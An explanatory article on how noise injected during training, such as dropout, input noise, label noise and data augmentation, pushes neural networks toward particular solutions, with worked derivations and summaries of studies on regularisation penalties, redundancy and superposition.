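# How noise injected during training becomes structure that a neural network exploits

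## What does it mean for a network to exploit the noise it was trained with?

Noise injection means deliberately adding randomness to a neural network's training, usually to make the network more robust or improve its performance on data outside its training set. Engineers delete some of the network's internal values at random, add random numbers to its inputs, crop and recolour its training images, or swap words in its training text. They also use noise for protection, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a language model or stopping a network from hiding messages in its output. All this randomness follows fixed statistical rules, and training can fit a network to those rules just as it fits the network to the data.

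### How training works and where the noise enters

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by adjustable numbers, its weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights start out random and the outputs start out useless. A loss function then scores how wrong the outputs are on a small batch of examples. Calculus gives the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in weight space that would raise the loss fastest, and the training program moves every weight a little the opposite way:

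new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

After many thousands of such steps, units in the middle ("hidden") layers respond to features, which are properties of the input that help with the task, such as edges or pen strokes.

A large network can fit a small training set almost perfectly in many ways, most of which work worse on new examples. This problem, called overfitting, is the usual reason for injecting noise. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce it. On each training example, they set each hidden unit's activation to zero with probability 0.5, so that no unit could rely on any other being present. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best earlier result for a plain network was 160 errors. Dropout with a cap on the size of the weights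 reduced this to about 130, and also deleting a random 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

At test time, Hinton and colleagues kept every unit and halved the outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active. Engineers can instead correct for this during training by dividing each surviving activation by 1 − p, where p is the probability of deleting a unit. This keeps the average activation unchanged, but the noise still pushes the weights in a definite direction.

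Noise can also enter through the inputs, labels, activations, weights and gradients (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026, *Regularisation in neural networks*). Engineers often add Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel or activation. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of the examples and keeps the original labels, since a rotated picture of a cat still shows a cat. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), random cropping, one such alteration, raised an image classifier's test accuracy from about 86% to about 89%. Language models have another source of randomness. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some kinds of training then adjust the weights based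 on a reward for the resulting text.

These techniques overlap. In *Dropout as data augmentation*, Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015) took the activations that a network produced under dropout and searched for an altered image that would produce nearly the same activations without dropout. They then trained on the altered images. Their small two-layer networks were about as accurate as networks trained with dropout, so noise inside a network can act much like noise on its input.

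### The noise distribution and the draw

Sabuncu (2020), in *Intelligence plays dice*, notes that a random fluctuation can have a well-understood probability distribution even if it is unpredictable in any single case. Almost everything about exploiting noise depends on the difference between the noise distribution and a single draw from it. The distribution is the rule, such as "delete each unit with probability 0.5". A draw is the set of values the rule produces on one occasion, such as the list of units deleted for one photograph.

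Under that rule, a layer of 2,500 units has 2^2500 possible patterns of deletion, so a pattern practically never repeats, and no setting of the weights can be fitted to the next one in particular. The share of deleted units varies little, though, and is between 48% and 52% about 95% of the time. Over thousands of training steps, the effects of individual patterns on the weights largely cancel, while the effects of the rule add up. Bouthillier and colleagues thought this small variation made dropout's distortions too uniform. When they also drew a new deletion probability for each example, their networks became more accurate.

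A network can memorise random noise when training reuses the same draw. Zhang and colleagues gave each training image a random label and kept it throughout training. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifiers fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but scored about 10% on new images, which is chance level. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. If the labels had been redrawn on every pass, there would have been nothing to memorise.

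A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic formula, so the same starting value (the seed) always yields the same sequence, which raises the question of whether a network could learn the formula. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, on scaled-down versions of the default generator in NumPy, a numerical library. The models predicted generators with up to 2^22 internal states. They first needed to see a number of outputs equal to roughly half the square root of the number of states, or about 1,000 outputs at that size. NumPy's real generator has 2^128 states. If the trend held that far, a model would need some nine billion billion outputs, so ordinary training noise looks safe from this kind of prediction.

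Networks can exploit cruder patterns in their training noise. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, showed this with diffusion models, image generators that learn by predicting the noise that the training program has mixed into a picture. They generated the noise with simple formulas in which each value depends on earlier ones, then adjusted the values so that each one, taken alone, followed the usual bell curve. In the cleanest experiment they also replaced the pictures with fresh random values, which left nothing to learn except the noise. With independent noise, the best achievable loss on this task is 0.184, and their networks reached 0.187. With patterned noise, the loss could fall below 0.184. When the researchers tested the same networks on independent noise, the loss rose above 0.184. Shuffling the noise values, which keeps every number but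 destroys the order, removed most of the advantage.

In one run on real photographs, the network most likely fitted the particular sequence of numbers used in training, beyond the rule that generated them. The training loss kept falling, to about 0.022, while the loss on new noise from the same formula rose to about 0.048. The experiments used small models and noise with much more obvious patterns than a good random number generator produces, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters.

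### Four ways to exploit noise

The examples here are invented; real cases are rarely so tidy.

A network can adapt how it stores information to the noise distribution. Suppose dropout deletes each unit with probability 0.1, and a network that sorts animal pictures stores "has whiskers" in a single unit. It loses that fact on one picture in ten. If it stores the fact in three units, it loses all three copies on only one picture in a thousand. Training therefore favours storing copies, and the network doesn't need to predict which units will be deleted.

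A network can also recover information that the noise did not destroy. Suppose a hundred thermometers in one room each report the temperature with an independent random error of about 5 degrees. A single reading is nearly useless, but the average of all hundred is off by only about half a degree, and a network can easily compute that average in its first layer. This kind of leftover information is why some image generators always produce pictures of medium brightness.

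Sometimes the random value itself is a useful input. Suppose the task is to answer "left" and "right" equally often, and the input includes a random number between 0 and 1 that the engineers meant as a disturbance. A deterministic network has no randomness of its own, but it can answer "left" whenever the number is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise.

Finally, a network can use a trace of the noising procedure as a cue. Suppose a team has too few photographs of cats and makes more by rotating the ones it has. Rotation leaves black triangles in the corners of the picture. The network can then do well in training by labelling any picture with black corners a cat, but it will mislabel rotated photographs of dogs.

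A milder version of such a trace may show up in language models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model repeatedly on the same limited text. Its best loss on unseen text was 4.015 without noise. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with a mask marker lowered the loss to 3.910, and replacing the same share with random tokens lowered it to 3.841. Chen and colleagues think the marker makes the task too easy because it explicitly shows where a token is missing, whereas with random tokens the model must work out from context which ones are wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

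"Exploit" implies no intention in any of these cases. As Deng and colleagues stress, the loss depends on the actual random values drawn. The gradient therefore depends on them too. The engineer's reason for adding the noise is not an input to gradient descent. If a change in the weights lowers the loss, training makes that change, whether the improvement comes from the data or from a regularity in the noise.

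### Adaptation, dependence and harmful dependence

Adaptation is any lasting change that the noise makes to what a network learns, and it is often the whole reason for adding the noise. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on clean text plus copies with randomly masked tokens. They estimated that the masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The benefit remains when the model is in use, even though no tokens are masked then. Adaptation does not always help, however. Opperman and colleagues compared common techniques, including dropout, on ten datasets and found that the same technique could help on one and hurt on another.

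A network may go further and depend on the noise, so that removing, rescaling or replacing it changes the network's performance or behaviour. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 categories. Two of the distortions look much alike to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on one of these recognised more than 70% of images with that same noise. A network trained on every distortion except one of the two recognised only 11 to 14% of images with the noise left out of its training, where guessing gives about 6%.

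A network trained on clean photographs also scored close to chance on both kinds of noise, so in this case training with noise had mostly failed to help rather than done harm. Dependence on the noise is harmful when it makes a network perform worse than one trained without the noise, under conditions its users will meet, or when it produces the behaviour that the noise was meant to prevent.

Training on noise does not have to tie a network to one distribution. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) carefully tuned the strength of Gaussian noise, then further trained an existing classifier with that noise on half of the images. Accuracy on images with blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, none of which were in the training, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to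 75.9%. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise, so the amount of noise may matter as much as its kind.

### How to tell

The most direct test is to train matched networks with and without the noise. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) did this for dropout in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, using three language models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights, that each went through their training text once. The versions without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Even using dropout for only the first 35% of training gave worse results than using none. A model that sees each text once hardly overfits, so dropout has little to correct. Developers had already been moving away from it. Early work used a rate of 0.5, BERT and GPT-2 used 0.1, and LLaMA's developers reported no dropout.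 A comparison like this shows that the noise changed the network, but not which regularity the network used, if any.

Changing the noise at test time gets closer to that, but it needs a control because almost any network does worse on unfamiliar inputs. Deng and colleagues had a good one, networks trained on independent noise, which stayed near the 0.184 mark when tested on patterned noise. The advantage therefore appeared only after training on the pattern, and not simply because patterned noise was easier to predict. In the examples shown, two networks trained on patterned noise also generated better digits when they started from the same kind of noise than when they started from independent noise.

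The remaining test is to look inside the network trained with noise for structure that a network trained without it lacks. Hinton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen first-layer features from each of two digit classifiers, one trained with dropout and one without. The dropout features looked like simple pen strokes, and the others were hard to interpret. They took this as confirmation that dropout makes units useful on their own, but a visual impression is weak evidence for that claim. A network can also contain structure that it doesn't use. To check whether the network uses a structure, researchers delete or replace it, which is called ablation, and measure what the network can no longer do.

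## Why does noise that averages to zero still push training in a definite direction?

Suppose a network's output for some example is exactly right, and noise then moves it up by 1 on half of the training steps and down by 1 on the other half. The output is still right on average, but the squared error is 1 on every step, because squaring removes the sign. Deviations in opposite directions cancel in the output and add up in the loss. For squared error this holds for any random output:

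average squared error = (error of the average output)² + variance of the output

When the loss is squared error, its expected value is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. Noise that averages to zero in the output leaves the first term unchanged but adds the second. Gradient descent updates therefore have a steady component towards weights that pass on less of the noise.

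### Small noise on the inputs

Other losses need an approximation. Hold the weights and the label fixed and write the loss as ℓ(x), where x stands for the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Add to each input an independent random number εᵢ with mean zero and variance σ², the average of its square. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives the loss near x in terms of its slopes and its curvature:

ℓ(x + ε) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

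Now average over many draws. Each εᵢ averages to zero, so the slope terms vanish. The product of two different εs also averages to zero, because they are independent. Only the squares are left, and they average to σ²:

expected loss ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ²

The sum on the right is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the diagonal entries in the table of second derivatives. The noise therefore acts as a regulariser, a term that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here it favours solutions whose loss curves upwards less steeply around the training examples.

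The usual reference for this result is Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, although Bishop credited the expansion itself to an earlier paper by A. R. Webb. His own contribution was a simpler form of the penalty. For the loss ½(y − t)², where y is the output and t the target, each second derivative has two parts:

∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ² = (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

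The last part of the penalty can be negative, so the penalty has no guaranteed lower limit and is awkward to minimise directly. (Bishop's paper prints an extra factor of one half on this part, which doesn't affect his argument.) Bishop showed that this part drops out at the minimum. A flexible enough network with plenty of data outputs the average target for each input, to within a correction proportional to σ², so y − t averages to nearly zero. The remaining penalty is half the noise variance times the squared slopes of the output. Small input noise therefore favours smooth functions, whose output changes little when the input does. An engineer could also minimise this remaining penalty directly, without adding noise.

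In a linear model, the slopes are the weights, and the output has no curvature to neglect. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that Gaussian input noise is then exactly equivalent to ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss.

### The exact penalty for dropout

Dropout adds large noise. At a drop probability of 0.5, it either zeroes or doubles each activation. In linear regression, however, the squared error is quadratic in the inputs, so a second-order expansion gives the noise's average effect exactly at any drop probability.

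Because dropout divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p, the average of each input is still xⱼ. The average square is xⱼ²/(1 − p), and subtracting xⱼ² leaves a variance of xⱼ² p/(1 − p). The model multiplies each input by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results. Because dropout deletes inputs independently, the variances add up too, and the output has variance p/(1 − p) Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ². Putting this into the formula for average squared error and adding up over the training examples i gives:

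expected loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + p/(1 − p) Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) derived this penalty in *Dropout*. They use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so the penalty is scaled by (1 − p)/p. This factor is 1/9 at a drop probability of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. Unlike plain ridge regression, dropout penalizes a weight more if its input is usually large.

A small example shows what this does to the way a model uses its inputs. There are two inputs, both always equal to 1, the target is 1, and p = 0.5. Without dropout, any two weights that sum to 1 give zero loss, so training has no reason to prefer one split over another. With dropout, a model that uses one input with weight w has an expected loss of

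(1 − w)² + w²

which is smallest at w = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The model is exactly right when the input survives and outputs 0 when it does not. If the model uses both inputs with weight w each, the expected loss is

(1 − 2w)² + 2w²

which is smallest at w = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. The output is now 4/3 when both inputs survive and 2/3 when one does, so it is never exactly right. But the model loses everything only a quarter of the time instead of half the time. With k identical inputs the best loss is 1/(k + 1), so each further copy helps, though by less and less.

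Gradient descent moves the weights toward the even split. If the weights are a and b, the first part of the loss pushes both equally, and the penalty a² + b² pulls the larger one harder toward zero. Each step multiplies the difference a − b by 1 − 2 × step size, so the two weights converge to the same value.

The gain depends on deleting the inputs independently. If a single coin flip decided whether to delete both inputs, the expected loss would depend only on a + b, and the second copy would not help. The example also assumes that the inputs are already identical. A deep network has to build its own copies out of limited capacity, and only measurement can show whether it does.

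In models that output a probability, the dropout penalty also favours confident predictions. For logistic regression, the simplest such classifier, Wager and colleagues found that the approximate penalty for each example contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability. This factor is largest at q = 1/2. A feature also adds nothing to the penalty on examples where it is zero, so a model can give a rare but informative feature a large weight without a large penalty. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On test examples with at least one useful feature present, dropout reached 73% accuracy and ordinary ridge-style regularisation reached 66%. Over all examples, the figures were 55% and 53%, since most examples contained no useful features.

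### Noise with and without preferred axes

Independent Gaussian noise on the two inputs would also favour an even split, because its penalty is σ²(a² + b²). The two kinds of noise differ in their effects when the same information is arranged differently across the inputs. If the two inputs are plotted as the point (1, 1) on a plane, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to (√2, 0), so the first input carries all the information and the second is always zero. An earlier layer of a network could easily make this change, and without noise it would not matter.

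Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction (isotropic noise) affects the spread-out and concentrated layouts equally. With variance 1, the best expected loss is 1/3 for both. With dropout at p = 0.5, the best expected loss is 1/3 for the spread-out layout and 1/2 for the concentrated one. Dropout deletes units, and each unit is an axis, so how much stored information it destroys depends on the direction in which the network stores it.

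Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert (2019), in *Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks*, derived the penalty for multiplicative noise with any pattern of correlation between units. If all units share the same random factor, the penalty in linear regression is proportional to the model's average squared output, regardless of how much each unit contributes to that output. Rotating the inputs then leaves the penalty unchanged, whereas it changes the penalty when the factors are independent, as in dropout.

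A privileged basis is a set of axes, usually the individual units, with which features line up more than chance would explain. Dropout singles out the units as special axes, but in the linear case it favours spreading a feature over several units rather than giving each feature its own. Even with isotropic noise, the axes may not stay equivalent, because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and that alone breaks the symmetry.

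### Noise on the labels

If the training program adds a fresh random number with mean zero and variance σ² to the target at each step, the expected squared error rises by exactly σ², whatever the weights are. Because this increase is constant, it doesn't change the gradient of the expected error. Label noise still changes what networks learn, because each noisy step moves the weights and those movements do not cancel.

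The smallest example has two weights, a and b, an input of 1 and an output of a × b. The target is 1. Any pair with ab = 1 is a perfect fit, including a = 4, b = 1/4 and a = b = 1. Let e be the output minus the noisy label on some step, and η the step size. For the loss ½e², gradient descent changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea. Squaring both and subtracting gives:

new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²e²)

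The sign of e has disappeared, so the two weights become slightly more equal in size whether the label was too high or too low. Without label noise, e goes to zero once the model fits, and the weights stop where they are. Label noise keeps e from settling at zero, so the weights keep drifting along the set of perfect fits towards a = b = 1. The drift is slow because it depends on the square of the step size. With η = 0.01 and labels off by 1 in either direction, fitting the target takes a few dozen steps, while halving the imbalance takes several thousand.

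Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for smooth networks of any shape. Among all weight settings with zero training error, the stable ones under label noise are local minima of

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇h(xᵢ)‖²

where n is the number of training examples and ∇h(xᵢ) lists how much the output for example i changes with each weight. In the two-weight model this quantity is a² + b². Label noise therefore favours solutions whose output is insensitive to small changes in the weights, whereas input noise favours insensitivity to the inputs. In their experiments, small networks trained on 12 points in a plane without label noise all fitted the points, but with curves that depended on their random starting weights. With label noise, they converged to simple, nearly straight connections between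 the points.

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When a ReLU unit outputs zero, small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output, so the unit contributes nothing to the quantity above. Switching a unit off on an example is therefore one way to reduce that quantity. Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) observed this effect in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*. They trained a network with 240 hidden units to tell points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on a slightly smaller one. With clean labels, a typical input activated about 94 units, and the test error was 49%, hardly better than guessing. With a random label substituted on 20% of training steps, about 47 units were active and the error fell to 21%. On handwritten digits, 10% label noise reduced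 the active share from 25% to 6% and also lowered the test error.

Making units inactive does not always help a network. When Cornacchia and colleagues made every label random, the biases (adjustable constants added to each unit's input) became so negative that the units responded to almost no input. In networks without biases, the weights shrank to nearly zero. On small colour photographs, label smoothing, which replaces the random label with its average effect, reduced the share of active units in the second-to-last layer from 46.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy was slightly above 92% with or without it.

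The theory and the experiments conflict on one point. Blanc and colleagues found that the effect disappears in ReLU networks with only one trainable layer, which fits the example, since fixing b also fixes the output's sensitivity to a. But Cornacchia and colleagues got similar sparsity on digits with one trainable layer, probably because they used a classification loss. With that loss, random labels do change the expected loss, because a confident output produces a very large loss whenever the label is wrong, so the noise pushes directly against large outputs.

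*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-weight picture to wide networks. It proves that label noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which steadily shrinks the first-layer weights. The network then leaves the regime in which its weights barely move from their random starting values, and its units line up with the true solution. In a standard image classifier, which the proof does not cover, label noise raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The classifier also kept more of its accuracy after a large share of its weights was deleted.

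### Where the small-noise approximation fails

The expansion for input noise stops at second order, and the omitted terms matter when the noise is stronger. Wager and colleagues compared the exact and approximate penalties for logistic regression. The approximation was generally good, but it was too high for predictions near 50% and too low for very confident ones. When the model was trained to sort newsgroup posts, the approximation tracked the true dropout penalty for most of training and drifted from it only as the model became highly confident. Srivastava and colleagues point out that deep networks have no simple exact formula to compare with. But they found that multiplying activations by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as dropout worked about as well, with 0.95% errors on digits against 1.08% for dropout. This suggests that the mean and variance account for much of dropout's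 effect on accuracy even when the noise is large.

ReLU units cause a different problem for local expansions, because their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. A unit with an input of −0.1 is off, and its slope and curvature are both zero, so a local expansion predicts that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 will have no effect. In fact the noise switches the unit on in about 42% of draws and raises its average output from zero to about 0.15. The expansion misses this because it uses only the derivatives at the original input, which don't reflect the kink a short distance away.

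The term Bishop dropped to simplify his result vanishes only where the errors average out, and during training they do not. Theorists commonly drop the corresponding term for noise on the weights too, although it is the only part of the curvature that contains information about units switching on or off. In experiments reported in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) found that this term significantly affected how well networks generalised. They therefore dispute the long-held view that weight noise is equivalent to a penalty on slopes alone.

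### Escaping the noise by enlarging the signal

All these penalties assume that the network cannot change the noise relative to the signal. Sometimes it can. Let a hidden unit compute h = ax from an input x = 1, add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to h, and multiply the result by an outgoing weight b. With a target of 1, the expected loss is

(1 − ab)² + b²

If a = 1, the best choice is b = 1/2, with a loss of 1/2. If a = 10, the best b is about 0.1, and the loss is about 0.01. The incoming weight makes the signal ten times larger, and the outgoing weight then shrinks signal and noise together, so the noise almost disappears. The larger a is, the closer the loss gets to zero.

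This works only because a trainable weight comes before the noise. If the same noise enters at the input, the output is ab(x + ε), so every weight scales the signal and the noise together. The expected loss then depends only on the product ab and cannot fall below 1/2, whatever the size of a. Enlarging the hidden activation does not help against dropout either, because deleting a larger activation makes a larger error. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) gives the general formulas for a network with a linear output layer. Fixed Gaussian noise on hidden activations adds a penalty on the squared outgoing weights alone, while the dropout penalty multiplies each squared outgoing weight by the squared activation. Doubling every activation and halving every outgoing weight therefore cuts the Gaussian penalty to a quarter and leaves the dropout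 penalty unchanged.

A network can also reduce the noise itself if the noise arrives through a trainable weight. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection as a Probe of Deep Learning Dynamics*, added a unit that output only random numbers and connected it to a classifier through trainable weights. At moderate noise strengths, training shrank these weights towards zero. This happened even when each example kept the same random number throughout training, a number the network could in principle have used to memorise the example. With stronger noise, the loss rose sharply and then recovered, and with the strongest noise, training failed.

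Fixed noise on hidden activations can still be useful. Poole and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units and counted 154 test errors without noise, 110 with dropout and 85 with additive Gaussian noise. Enlarging the signal takes training time, and a cap on the incoming weights, like the one Hinton and colleagues used with dropout, limits how large the signal can get.

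## How does dropout change the way a network stores its features?

When two inputs carry the same information, dropout favours using both equally. But a hidden layer has a limited number of units, so each extra copy of a feature takes up room that another feature could have used. Dropout can therefore change both how many units store each feature and how many features the layer stores.

### Units, directions and superposition

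In the simplest layout, each unit stores one feature. Many units in real networks instead respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call such units polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one possible cause. A layer with m units has m dimensions, and a feature can be any direction in that space. If the directions overlap, the layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They showed this in a very small network, the ReLU output model:

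h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is a list of feature values, h is a shorter list of hidden activations, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. The same weights W compress the features and expand them again, and b is a list of biases.

Suppose there are two features and only one hidden unit. The network can set h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuild the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If x₂ is 0.5 instead, h falls to 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong. But if each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only one input in 400. Superposition therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks, but are much less sure that the geometry of their small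 models carries over.

A unit can also be polysemantic without any superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough. If two units store one feature each and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. The layer still stores two features, and a decoder can separate them perfectly because their directions remain at right angles.

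### The cost of protection against deletion

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treated each layer as a noisy communication channel. Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout, meaning the most information it can pass on, and let D be the fraction of units that dropout deletes. If the network stores information without any redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of whatever is left. After N such layers, the remaining capacity is about

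C(1 − D)^N

Error correction avoids this decay. The network stores some information redundantly, and each layer uses the surviving units to restore what dropout deleted. The capacity is then about

C(1 − D)

regardless of the number of layers. With D = 0.1 and 12 layers, a network without redundancy keeps 28% of its capacity, while one with ideal error correction keeps 90%.

Copying is the simplest kind of error correction. A feature stored in a single unit per layer survives all 12 layers in 28% of dropout draws. If three units per layer store it and every layer recreates the missing copies, it survives in about 99%. Copying this way takes three times as many units, while better codes spread many features jointly over many units and need far fewer extra ones.

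Such codes can carry at most C(1 − D), because on average only a fraction 1 − D of the units survive to pass on what they carry. Knowing which units were deleted would not raise this limit. Marshall and Kirchner show that a network can nearly reach it, assuming that units output zero only when deleted. ReLU units often output zero without being deleted, so real networks probably do worse.

Marshall and Kirchner also tested whether networks learn error correction. They trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and estimated how much information about the input remained in each layer. The information did not decay exponentially with depth, which it would have done without redundancy. They then trained image autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, at several dropout rates. Copies of a feature vary together, so in a redundant layer most of the variation in the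 activations lies along a few directions. Higher dropout rates generally produced this pattern. But a layer that stored fewer features would also show it, so this measurement can't distinguish the two.

### Fewer features, each in more units

In a linear network, dropout can have both effects at once. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed a network with one hidden layer that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Dropout adds this penalty to its loss:

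p/(1 − p) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖⁴

where p is the drop probability and ‖uᵢ‖ is the overall size of the weights of hidden unit i. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but can change the penalty, which is smallest when all units have equally large weights. Mianjy and colleagues proved that every best solution has this property. They also proved that dropout reduces the strength of every stored direction by the same amount and removes any direction weaker than that amount.

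For example, suppose a network with two hidden units receives two independent inputs, each with an average square of 1, and must output the first at full strength and the second at one fifth. Without dropout, it can do this perfectly. At p = 0.1, the best solution has strengths of 0.94 and 0.14 and spreads each input evenly over both units. At p = 0.5, the strengths are 0.67 and 0, so the network ignores the second input and both units store the first. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends this kind of analysis to some deeper linear networks.

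Copies also appear in nonlinear networks. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, using starting weights that ordinary training would barely change. With dropout, the units' incoming weights gathered around a few shared directions. Two ReLU units whose incoming weights (including the bias) point the same way compute the same function up to scale, so the network is equivalent to a narrower one. This clustering is more direct evidence of copying than the spread of variation in the autoencoders.

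Zhang and Xu also replaced dropout with an explicit penalty on the squared contribution of each hidden unit to the output. After training on 1,000 digit images, networks with either dropout or the penalty reached over 88% test accuracy, compared with 79% for a network with neither. Most of dropout's benefit here therefore seems to come from its average effect on the loss, and does not require actually deleting units.

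Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active units of its own. Ideally, each of those units picks out one feature of the original network. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the sparse autoencoder's total activation, the number of effective features is

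F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In 100 toy models where the researchers could determine the correct value from the weights, F had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

The dropout experiment used small networks trained on a task called multi-task sparse parity. The input has 15 numbers. Three of them select one of three tasks, and the other 12 are bits, four for each task. The network must report whether the number of ones among the selected task's four bits is odd. The hidden layer had 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

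The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose. Narrow layers lost features sharply, while wide layers were less sensitive. This fits the idea that copies of a feature take up room that other features could use, since a wide layer has more room.

Bereska and colleagues reconcile this fall with Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout should make units more polysemantic. Polysemantic units are often taken as a sign of superposition, but the number of features per unit can rise while the number in the layer falls. Suppose a layer of 12 units stores 12 features, one in each unit. Under dropout, it might instead store 6 features in 4 units each. Every unit then responds to 2 features, although the layer stores half as many as before. A good sparse autoencoder counts a feature spread over four units only once, because the four activations change together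 along a single direction.

The two accounts therefore agree. Marshall and Kirchner's diagrams already distinguish a redundant polysemantic code, which can recover from dropout, from a superposition code, which cannot.

Bereska and colleagues did not measure how many units stored each feature, though, so the role of copying in their experiment is an interpretation. They call the result preliminary. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the network may have failed to learn some of the missing features rather than given them up to make room.

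*Superposition and Dropout*, an informal study of the ReLU output model, trained a model without dropout only until it performed as badly as the dropout model. It still had much more superposition than the dropout model, so poor performance alone did not explain the difference. Dropout generally reduced superposition, but slightly increased it when features were usually present and differed in importance.

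Dropout can also reorganise a network without much effect on its accuracy. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) compared classifiers trained with and without dropout that performed almost equally well. With dropout, the geometry of the output units was distinctive enough to identify which class each unit stood for in 100% of cases, compared with 38% without it. But the input units' positions in the image were easier to recover in networks trained without dropout.

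### Whether features line up with the units

Without dropout, the hidden layer of the ReLU output model has no privileged basis. Replacing W with OW, for any rotation O, leaves WᵀW unchanged because OᵀO is the identity, so the network's outputs stay the same. Dropout on the hidden layer breaks this symmetry and can therefore create a privileged basis.

The evidence on how dropout changes the directions of features is informal. In one set of experiments, many models with two hidden units learned features of equal importance, each present 20% of the time. Without dropout, the directions of the longest feature vectors were spread evenly around a circle. At low dropout rates, they avoided the hidden units' axes. Above a rate of about 50%, they lined up with the axes. Larger models showed the same alignment at high rates. With dense features, which are present on most inputs, the effect was much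 weaker or absent. The experiments did not show why.

The result at low dropout rates matches Mianjy and colleagues' linear theory. With one input and two hidden units, the theory's best solutions lie on the diagonals, as far as possible from both axes. The alignment at high rates doesn't follow from that theory, but overlapping features give spreading a disadvantage that is absent from the linear model.

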